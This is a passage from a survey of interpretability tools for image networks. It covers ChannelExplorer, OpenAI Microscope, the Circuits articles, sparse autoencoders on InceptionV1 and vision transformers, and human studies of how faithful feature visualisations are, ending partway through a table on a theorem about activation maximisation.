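*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a tool for finding where in a network two classes become hard to tell apart. It uses only activations, without feature visualisations or attribution, so it can handle many kinds of network with image-like layers, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. It does not handle transformers.

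The user picks some classes, and the program selects a few images that represent the variety within each. It then summarizes each channel's response to each image as one number. By default, it ignores the activations' signs, drops those below a threshold it picks automatically, and adds up the rest. With a threshold of 1, a channel with activations of 9, −8, 0.5 and 0.2 would get 17. Ignoring the signs prevents the 9 and the −8 from nearly cancelling out, but it also means that channels that respond with 9 and −9 get the same number.

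There are three main views of these numbers. A scatterplot shows each image as a point, so that overlapping clusters suggest that a layer confuses two classes. The program also looks for clusters before flattening the data and draws outlines around them, because the flat picture can separate points that are really close. A second view compares every pair of images by their strongest channels:

J = (channels in both sets) / (channels in either set)

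If each image has 100 such channels and the two share 60, then J is 60/140, or about 0.43. The third view is a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image. A channel that responds to only one class shows up as a dark stripe across that class's columns. Clicking a cell overlays the channel's activations on that image.

With these views, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found that ImageNet's "ox" class falls into two clusters, one of musk oxen and one of bulls. In the "tiger cat" class, a separate cluster contained photographs of tigers, which were probably mislabelled. These findings are the strongest evidence that the tool is useful, because anyone can check them by looking at the photographs.

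Removing channels provides a second kind of evidence. In the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, a later version of the network, some channels responded mainly to borders and corners. The team used the heatmap's ranking to decide which channels to remove. Removing 74% of the block's channels lowered mean average precision, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.500 to 0.498 on 50,000 images. The drop may be small just because the block has many spare channels. The team compared the result with two standard methods that removed 40% of a layer's weights from a different network, VGG16. Removing 74% of the InceptionV3 block's channels at random would have been a better check of the ranking.

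The team also tested the tool on nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning. Each session lasted one hour and used 25 images from five classes. The team calls the students expert users in its summary of the work, though only four were working with deep learning. All nine agreed that white sharks and tiger sharks were the most easily confused classes. When asked to pick misleading channels, they all chose from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing those channels did not change the network's performance. But the heatmap ranks channels by how well they distinguish the classes, with the weakest at the bottom, so the students may have followed the order of the rows. The study had no comparison group using another tool, and one of the developers ran the sessions.

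The pairwise view and the heatmap become hard to read with more than about 50 images. A channel that looks useless for five classes may still matter for some of the other 995. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that using the tool well requires a solid understanding of neural networks.

### What each view keeps

| View | Covers | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron groups | one layer, one photograph | where each group fires | differences between channels within a group |
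| Activation atlas | one layer, up to a million images | common combinations of channels | the source image and position, and rare combinations |
| Summit | nine layers, one class | frequently strong channels and the links between them | positions, exact strengths and suppression |
| ChannelExplorer | a few dozen images, layer by layer | each channel's overall response to each image | signs and, until the user clicks, positions |

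Each method would treat the hands in the tench photographs differently. With neuron groups, the fingers in one photograph might form their own group, and the group's attribution would estimate whether they raised the score for "tench". An atlas filtered for "tench" could show hands among its icons and, if the cells were sized by how many activations they contain, roughly how common they are, but it would not connect them to the fish. Summit does connect them, through a channel that responds to hands holding fish, but it doesn't estimate the channel's effect on the score. ChannelExplorer might separate the photographs with an angler from those without, but the user would have to notice what the photographs in each cluster have in common.

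## Public catalogues of units and browsable circuits

A public catalogue gives every unit in a network its own page with a fixed address, so readers can look up any unit they want. Neuron groups, atlases and class graphs leave out most units, and their designers decide which ones. A catalogue gives a poorer overview than these tools, but it makes checking what someone has written about a particular unit much easier.

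When OpenAI released its catalogue, Microscope, in April 2020, it gave the example of a researcher proposing that channel 447 of mixed4c detects cars, and that the network builds this detector from a wheel detector (mixed4b, channel 373) and a window detector (mixed4b, channel 237). If each number links to a page, a sceptical colleague can look at all three channels in seconds.

### OpenAI Microscope

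Microscope covered a small set of often-studied networks, which OpenAI compared to the model organisms of biology. OpenAI's announcement gives the number as eight in one place and nine in another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* also reports nine, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2. The collection later grew to 13 networks. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov worked on adding CLIP, the model that matches images with text, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

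A user chose a location in the network and then a technique for viewing it. Most techniques worked at only one level. Synced (2020) quotes OpenAI explaining that feature visualisation applies to a unit but not to the layer that contains it. According to InfoQ, the catalogue offered optimised images, real images that strongly activate a unit, and plots of how units respond to families of artificial images. Such a plot might show how a channel's activation changes as a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees.

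These three kinds of evidence can correct each other. Real images can reveal things that an optimised picture misses, and an optimised picture can help show which objects in the real images matter. Artificial images vary one property at a time, but somebody first has to guess which property matters.

The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quotes the Microscope site, which said its main value was in providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing networks over the long term. Sharing one picture is useful because gradient ascent from different noise can produce different pictures of the same unit, so two researchers who each make their own might think they disagree about the network when they are only looking at different pictures. But if the shared picture is misleading, it will mislead everyone who uses it.

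OpenAI credits quick browsing with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody would have searched for these detectors by name, because they were unexpected. Making the pictures for a whole network can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, which is a lot of computing time for browsing without a particular question in mind.

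### Newer catalogues of neurons

By 2026, individual researchers had built similar sites. Akanksha Devkar's Hugging Face profile lists an "Inception V1 Microscope" with 5,804 units, the total number of channels in the three early convolutional layers and the nine Inception modules. Each unit's page shows an optimised picture and the ten ImageNet photographs that activated the channel most. Each photograph has a crop of the region most responsible beside it, so a reader can see whether the channel responded to, for example, a dog or the lawn around it. The site includes a warning that these images are evidence, not a definitive label. The ten photographs are also extreme cases, which probably account for very little of a channel's overall effect.

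Youngjin Shin, a research intern at KAIST AI in Seoul, made an interactive playground called *Feature Visualization* after the 2017 Distill article. It has more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units under six headings: channel, node, layer, logit, prob and joint (several units in one picture). Shin's home page, *Youngjin Shin*, uses "neurons" for the playground's "nodes". Seeing the different objectives side by side helps someone who wants to understand the technique. Devkar's site is better for looking up a channel that a paper mentions. Both cover only InceptionV1, so neither supports the comparisons between networks that Microscope was meant for.

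*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) provides a browser for 2,560 channels of one CLIP network. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has up to 100 photographs and a Lucid picture for each channel of that network. Bocini argues that a channel's selectivity, or how reliably it fires more for one concept than for everything else, is not enough to show that we understand it. Ten channels chosen for high selectivity all scored almost exactly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score could not rank them.

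Bocini therefore also measured how much CLIP's output changed when a channel's activation was zeroed or doubled, and how stable the activation was under noise and other small changes to the image. The average of the three scores explained about 20 percentage points more of the variation in how well people recognised the concept than selectivity alone. The study used only ten channels, so this is weak evidence for that particular average. But the argument applies to any page of pictures and photographs, since neither shows what the rest of the network does with the unit.

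### Following the weights

The Circuits articles, which Distill began publishing in March 2020, let readers look at the weights between the wheel detector and the car detector. The detectors' own pages don't show whether one feeds the other. In the articles on the first five layers of InceptionV1, readers can click a channel's picture to see the 50 channels in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer that are most strongly connected to it.

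A connection usually consists of several weights, one for each position in the filter. The strength of the connection from channel a to channel b is

strength(a → b) = √(sum over positions i, j of W[i, j]²)

where W[i, j] is the weight at row i and column j. For example, if a filter has weights of 3 and −4 and the rest are zero, the strength is 5. Because of the squares, a channel that strongly inhibits another ranks as high as one that strongly excites it.

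The list is a check on cherry-picking because a fixed rule produces it. It would include a connection that an author left out of a diagram because it didn't fit the explanation. For a channel in mixed3a, the list shows 50 of the 192 channels in the layer below. The other 142 have weaker connections, which could still matter in combination.

The displayed weights are also slightly simplified. In some branches, a 1×1 filter feeds a larger filter, and the network sets negative totals to zero between them. The articles show the product of the two sets of weights, which leaves out this step. A large weight shows only that one channel could affect another. If the first channel rarely fires, the connection has little effect.

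### A circle detector made from curves

One of the circuits ends in a mixed3a channel that detects small circles. This channel combines detectors for tiny curves in various orientations with a detector for very tiny circles, all from the layer below, conv2d2.

To detect a circle from curves, the filter needs each arc in the right place: one bulging upwards at the top, one bulging downwards at the bottom, and so on. Suppose for simplicity that there are four arcs, that each curve detector fires at 2 when its arc is present, and that each has a weight of 0.5 at the correct position. A full circle then adds 4 to the total, so if the channel's constant term is −3, its activation is 1. Three arcs give exactly 0, and a wavy line with a single arc gives −2, which the network sets to 0. The real channel has many more weights, and the primitive circle detector also contributes to its activation.

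The reader can keep clicking downwards to see that the tiny curves are made of short straight edges, which come from detectors in the first layers. In higher layers, circles and curves contribute to eye detectors, among other things.

In *Zoom In*, the first article of the series, Olah and colleagues examine larger curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation themselves form a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along that curve. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the artificial detectors behaved much like the originals. This is better evidence than a convincing diagram, because detectors built from a wrong explanation probably wouldn't have worked. Olah and colleagues also mention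 many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

A longer circuit detects dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps separate detectors for heads facing left and right, and these detectors inhibit each other. The network then combines them in channels that respond to both. Olah and colleagues were surprised, since the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

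### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* builds on such examples to make three claims, which Olah and colleagues call deliberately speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, though it is often just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, and people can study both rigorously.
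3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

This list is modelled on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive, while the third was badly wrong. The curve detectors support the list's second claim well, at least for early layers. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their support for the third was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. Many image networks might need these simple features, so finding them in several networks is little evidence that different networks also learn the same complex features, such as dog-head detectors.

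Circuits are appealing partly because claims about them can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. But circuits are tiny compared with the network, and fully explaining one of the network's predictions would require combining a great many of them.

### Neurons with several meanings

The first claim, that features are directions and not always single neurons, matters most for catalogues. If it is true, a site with one page per neuron may have pages for neurons that don't correspond to features.

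Channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars, is the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. But a unit can respond to seemingly unrelated things without being polysemantic. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a unit that responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, and it may respond to both because they have a similar texture.

Polysemantic neurons make a circuit very hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Perhaps only the connection from wheels to cars is useful to the network and the others are side effects, but a reader can't tell from the weight.

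In the layer mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a fairly pure car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs, instead of forming another pure car detector. They call this superposition, and think it lets the network represent more things with fewer neurons, provided those things seldom appear together.

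For example, suppose a layer has four neurons and has to represent six objects, each of which activates a different pair of neurons. Cars activate neurons 1 and 2. The next layer can detect cars by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting those of neurons 3 and 4. A car scores 2. An object that shares one neuron with cars scores 0, and the object that activates neurons 3 and 4 scores −2, which the network turns into 0. The network can therefore identify any of the six objects, as long as only one is present. If the picture contains both a car and the object that activates neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons fire, every detector gets 0, and the network can't identify either object.

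A catalogue of this layer would have four pages, each with photographs of three unrelated things, and no page for cars.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the six things from the four neurons. It describes the activations x at one position as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + f₃(x) · d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of a feature, each f(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training looks for directions that reproduce x well while keeping most features at zero. In the example, an autoencoder could describe a car as one feature on neurons 1 and 2, or as two separate features with one neuron each. The pressure to use few features favours the first description.

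Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the same five early layers that the Circuits articles had catalogued. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs and were trained on 5 billion sets of activations. Olah and colleagues had described the curve neurons in mixed3b as together covering every orientation. Gorton tested these neurons on artificial curves and found gaps at some orientations, which several of the autoencoder features filled. This result is persuasive because the gaps suggested in advance what the missing features should detect.

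The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into separate features. Channel 44 of conv2d1, which the Circuits articles had been unable to categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complicated edge patterns. Channel 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. In these, the feature that responded to both orientations was weaker and the single-orientation features were stronger.

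That result supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. A network has one fixed list of neurons, but each autoencoder produces its own list of features, so a useful link to a feature has to identify both the autoencoder and the copy of the network. The copy matters because, as Gorton found, Lucent's version of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

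Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without measuring how many features are clear. For mixed3b, the main autoencoder took as input only the channels from 5×5 filters. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that many features are spread over several filter sizes, so an autoencoder limited to one size will miss part of them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 channels.

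In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on the whole of each middle layer, from mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active features at each position and set the rest to zero. The one for mixed4d has 8,448 features, or 16 per channel. Bozoukov chose the k-sparse design partly because ordinary sparse autoencoders can waste much of their capacity on features that never activate. In one trained on a language model, only 12 million of 34 million features were in use.

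In mixed4b, the 5×5 filters were closely involved in features for animals that face left or right. Bozoukov traced two of these to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, and from there to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Bozoukov found these links by removing a feature's closest matching activations and looking for what changed most in the next layer. This tests whether one feature affects another, whereas a list of weights shows only that it could. As with Gorton's work, the evidence consists of selected examples. The autoencoders also trained only on the ten positions in each photograph with the strongest activations, so they had little chance to learn features for plain backgrounds. Bozoukov's suggestions for further work include a dashboard that shows every feature at once, with Microscope as the precedent.

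### Features in vision transformers

Neurons in vision transformers tend to be even more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks, so a catalogue of features is more useful for them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-labelled features from nearly every depth of three transformers: a standard classifier, CLIP and DINOv2.

The researchers first checked whether the features were easier to understand than neurons. Raters saw pictures for a random mixture of features and neurons, without knowing which was which, and judged each one interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. The researchers did the rating themselves, then repeated the test with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated features higher than neurons in every layer. Because the samples were random and the raters blind, this is much stronger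 evidence than a gallery of good examples. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where features can represent things like the gap between two objects.

Some features are familiar from InceptionV1. The transformer's second layer has curve detectors that together cover all orientations, which further supports the third claim in *Zoom In*. Other features reflect how transformers work. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one of the patches the network cuts the picture into.

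The researchers also built circuits from these features, using a relative of the attribution graphs for language models. They measured how much of a class's score a circuit preserves when the program fixes everything outside it at typical values:

faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

If the full network scores 10, the circuit scores 8 and an empty circuit scores 2, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

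| Circuit | Standard classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The features do much better than neurons, although part of the result comes from a correction for noisy gradients. Without that correction, the features reach 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%. Preserving the score also doesn't prove that the links inside the circuit are right. In a separate test on the standard classifier, the researchers removed features from one layer of a circuit and measured how far the later features fell. The average score was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits, so the selected links were better than chance but far from complete.

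Removing a feature is also the most direct way to test its label. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) compares this to experiments in which geneticists switch off a gene. A heatmap can suggest why a network gave an answer but offers no way to test that explanation.

*SALVE*, by Vegard Flovik, reports such tests on a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes. Weakening the weights tied to the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly changed accuracy on the other classes. Weakening a "tower" feature, which fires for both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps, mostly hurt accuracy on petrol pumps, because churches have other clues, such as stained glass. Photographs on a unit's page would show that both classes activate the tower feature, but not that the network needs it mainly for petrol pumps. The ten classes are very different, which makes this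 an easy case, and side effects were larger on a dataset with 100 classes.

### Public viewers of features

DinoVision is a public viewer for DINOv2, made by the researchers who wrote the Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull*. According to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, it shows 32,000 features as points on a map. The network cuts each image into 16 by 16 patches, and the viewer shows where in an image a feature fires. This resembles the channel heatmaps in the older tools, but for features.

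*Feature Atlas* shows each of the 12,288 features of an autoencoder for a small version of DINOv3 as a tile. Clicking a tile brings up its nearest neighbours, so a reader can look for groups of related features without knowing what they are called. According to the companion post, *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, the features are usually interpretable and come from a space of 384 dimensions, which works out to 32 features per dimension.

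Each tile is an image optimised so that its embedding (the list of 384 numbers the network produces for it) points as closely as possible in the feature's direction d. This may not be the image that activates the feature most, because an autoencoder uses one set of weights to compute how active a feature is and another to hold its direction. Photographs that activate the feature would help a reader notice this difference.

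The blind ratings of transformer features are a reason to expect that many entries in such viewers make sense, but the rated features came from different autoencoders, and a reader still has to judge each feature separately. A more basic doubt is whether concepts correspond to directions. DinoVision was built on that assumption, which is essentially the first claim of *Zoom In*, but its makers question it in the second part of the Kempner Institute's series and propose an alternative inspired by Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. If they are right, a map with one point per direction could have the same fault as a catalogue with one page per neuron.

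## Whether the pictures are faithful to the network

A feature visualisation is faithful if what a person sees in it is what makes the unit fire on ordinary images. The main argument for optimised pictures is that they separate what makes a unit fire from what merely accompanies it. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. An optimised picture full of eyes without faces would suggest that the unit responds to the eyes.

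If this argument is right, people who have seen optimised pictures of a unit should be good at predicting how it responds to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation in these terms:

utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without it)

where P is a probability. A picture with a utility of zero may look convincing, but its viewer has learned nothing that helps with prediction. Researchers have measured roughly this quantity since 2020, at first only for pictures made with the 2017 method.

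### Prediction experiments from 2020 to 2023

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the responses of InceptionV1's inner channels. In the basic version, one side of the screen showed nine images that activate a channel strongly, and the other showed nine at the opposite extreme. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. Participants clicked on the one they thought would activate the channel more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were optimised pictures in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

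| Participants | Reference images | Correct with optimised pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 | nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | one strong | 65% | 73% |

People did little better than chance without any reference images, so the optimised pictures helped. Photographs helped more, although the researchers had included them only as a simple baseline. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs.

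The second experiment found no significant difference between people who knew networks of this kind and people who didn't, though with only 23 participants it could have missed a small one. Channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so the published examples don't seem to have been unusually favourable. Some participants found the optimised pictures intuitive, while a few called them exhausting to interpret.

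The fairness of this comparison is debatable, because the references in one condition were photographs and so were the images that people had to judge. If most photographs that activate a channel contain a lawn, a participant can answer correctly by matching lawns, without knowing whether the channel responds to grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how a network treats natural images. That justifies using photographs to test prediction, but such a test doesn't show whether optimised pictures are better at revealing causes.

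Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this understanding with two partly covered copies of a photograph that strongly activated an inner channel. The MACO study later borrowed the task. A square of 90 by 90 pixels covered the part of the photograph where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. If the channel detects dogs' eyes, someone who understands this should pick the copy with the eyes visible as the one that activates the channel more. Knowing that lawns often accompany dogs should help less.

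Fifty people recruited online did the task in each of five conditions. The table also includes two simple rules that ignore the channel altogether.

| Reference images or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: pick the copy with the main object least covered | 63% |
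| Rule: pick the copy whose covered patch had less contrast | 63% |

The optimised pictures therefore helped by about seven percentage points, and photographs helped almost as much. This weakens the causal argument, because the task was the one most likely to show an advantage for optimised pictures.

The task was also rather insensitive, however. The blurred photographs showed where the important patch was and still didn't raise the score. Even the two researchers who designed the task did only one to six points better than the online participants. A square of fixed size may cover only half of the relevant feature, and for some photographs the square's two positions made little difference to the activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. A more sensitive task might reveal differences between the methods. In the version that Fel and colleagues used for output classes,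 only the MACO pictures helped significantly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also reports that experiment, suggests repeating it with meaningful directions in a layer instead of individual neurons.

Researchers had some reason to hope that bigger networks would be easier to read, because a network with more channels has less need to use one channel for several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the two-choice task of 2020 on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

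With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs were more helpful than optimised pictures for every network where the researchers compared the two. The optimised pictures tended to be less helpful for networks that classified images more accurately. This matters for the older tools because their makers tuned the optimisation method mostly on InceptionV1.

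The most damaging result came from making the task slightly harder. In the standard version, people choose between two photographs from the very ends of the channel's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used photographs that were less extreme but still around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimised pictures, and it also fell sharply when the references were photographs.

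The harder task would be unfair if a channel did something different at lower activations. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapers off smoothly. That makes a difference in behaviour less likely, but a polysemantic channel could respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another without producing separate peaks. Whether the task is fair makes little difference to a user of the tools. Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a typical channel's effect on the network comes from photographs outside the top 10%, and these experiments give little reason to think that an optimised picture helps people predict responses in that range.

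### A flaw in the task, and a study from 2026

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, and EnergyDPS were designed to make better pictures, but their main user studies mostly measured how understandable the pictures were, rather than whether people could use them to predict a unit's behaviour. A larger study tests prediction, and its first finding is a fault in the two-choice task.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that participants can get the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer, whatever the unit detects. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These give almost no information about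 what the unit detects, so without elimination people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

The two baselines differ enough to change a ranking. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer 26 or 27 points above its own, so the transformer ranks higher by that measure.

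This weakens some of the earlier findings more than others. The advantage of photographs over optimised pictures does not depend on elimination, since it also appeared in 2020 when participants saw no weakly activating references. The scores, including the 82% for optimised pictures, are too high. The comparison of large and small networks is less certain than it looked, because Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two of the nine networks.

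In their replacement task, participants study a feature and then either click where they think it fires in a new photograph or describe it in their own words, so they cannot answer by eliminating a wrong option. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of each network's image-processing part, which reduces the problem of polysemantic neurons. For each feature, participants see a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it fires in those photographs.

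To score a click, the program compares it with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked spot, and let m be the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), if p is at least m

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

Suppose the average lies at the 70th percentile, so m = 0.7. A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75, and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. A click on an average value always scores 0.5, which puts features that fire in a small area on the same scale as those that fire over a large one. The heatmap is itself an estimate, but scoring the clicks against a second kind of heatmap gave broadly the same ranking of networks.

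The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. "Supervised" networks learned from labelled images. The others are foundation models, trained without class labels for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and the two DINO models learned from images alone. The table shows click scores multiplied by 100. Higher agreement means that different people described the same feature more similarly.

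| Network | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised network of matching size. How well a network classified images did not predict how well people understood its features, which agrees with the 2023 study. People felt most confident about DINOv2, though they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. Feeling that you understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that you do, including when you browse a catalogue of attractive pictures.

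These scores are well above chance, but they don't show that the optimised pictures helped. Every participant saw the MACO picture together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the study can't separate what each contributed, and a participant who ignored the MACO picture might have done just as well.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Automatic scores would be much cheaper, but it is hard to know which to trust. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from language models. One model reads captions of image patches and guesses what a feature detects, and a second model uses that guess to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and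 real activations, and the researchers validated it in a user study. The standard measures for sparse autoencoders did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a good result on one of them is weak evidence that people can understand the features.

### Whether a picture takes the same path as a photograph

An optimised picture might strongly excite a network's "cat" output by a route that no photograph of a cat uses. It would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats, even if it looked like a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues propose a way to check this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023).

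They make a picture for each class of InceptionV1 with the 2017 method and run it through the network. At every layer they then compare the activations it produces with those of photographs of the same class. The comparison uses rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons are relatively active for both images. Even unrelated photographs have some activations in common, and two photographs of cats are never processed identically, so the researchers rescale the result:

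score = (S(picture, photograph) − S(different)) / (S(same) − S(different))

S(picture, photograph) is the average correlation between a class's picture and its photographs. S(same) is the average for two photographs of the same class, and S(different) is the average for photographs of different classes. Suppose that at one layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.30, and a cat photograph and the cat picture at 0.32. The score is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the picture resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

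The similarity scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a generated cat picture had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would.

Part of this difference is harmless. Optimised pictures have strange colours and repeated patterns, so the early layers, which respond to edges and colours, will probably process them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that if a picture is meant to explain the network, the middle and upper layers, which respond to more complex features such as parts of objects, should process it like a photograph. A rise in similarity near the last layer is weak evidence that the network processes both in the same way, since different processing can produce similar activations.

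A defender of optimised pictures could also object to the standard of comparison. Photographs of sheep are similar to each other partly because they share a grass background. An optimised picture is supposed to leave out the grass, and doing so lowers its score. This could explain a score somewhat below 1, but hardly one near 0, because the sheep's wool, legs and head should still add some similarity.

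A better objection is that the check covers only the output classes of one network, while most of the pictures in the Distill articles show inner channels. A picture for a class has to act through the whole network, but a picture for a channel in the inner layer mixed4a acts through far fewer layers. The researchers had a good reason to choose output classes, since everyone knows what a class unit should respond to, but the check doesn't show how pictures of inner channels would do.

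Newer methods may do better on this check. Görgün and colleagues compared pictures of five dog breeds in ResNet50's second-to-last layer. The 2017 method's pictures all landed in one spot far from any real photograph, while VITAL's landed among the photographs of the right breed. This result covers only one layer near the end of the network, where InceptionV1's pictures also scored highest.

### What the theorem rules out

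The same paper examines whether a better version of activation maximisation could ever be fully reliable. It treats a unit as a function f that assigns an activation f(x) to every possible image x. It then considers how well a person could predict f(x) for another image if feature visualisation worked perfectly and revealed the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values.

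There is always a safe guess, which is the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. It can never be wrong by more than half the range:

error ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activations from its two pictures can guarantee an error of less than half the range between the unit's minimum and maximum activations. For any unit, there is another with the same pictures, minimum and maximum on which the method is wrong by at least that much for some image. A second theorem states that the pictures cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

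Two units that respond differently to the same image can have identical optimised pictures. Suppose each unit looks at two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One computes 0.9 · left + 0.1 · right, and the other computes 0.1 · left + 0.9 · right. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so optimising either unit gives the same pictures. If only the left pixel is white, however, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1, and nobody could tell from the pictures which unit would give which output.

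These units are the simplest possible weighted sums. A unit in InceptionV1 can depend on up to 150,528 numbers, with a nonlinearity at every layer, so there are far more ways for units to share their extremes and differ elsewhere. The table shows what a person would need to know beforehand for the pictures to be enough.

| What is known about the unit | Can the pictures guarantee a good prediction? | Can they guarantee which extreme is closer? |
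|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| it belongs to a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| it only ever rises as its inputs rise | no | no |
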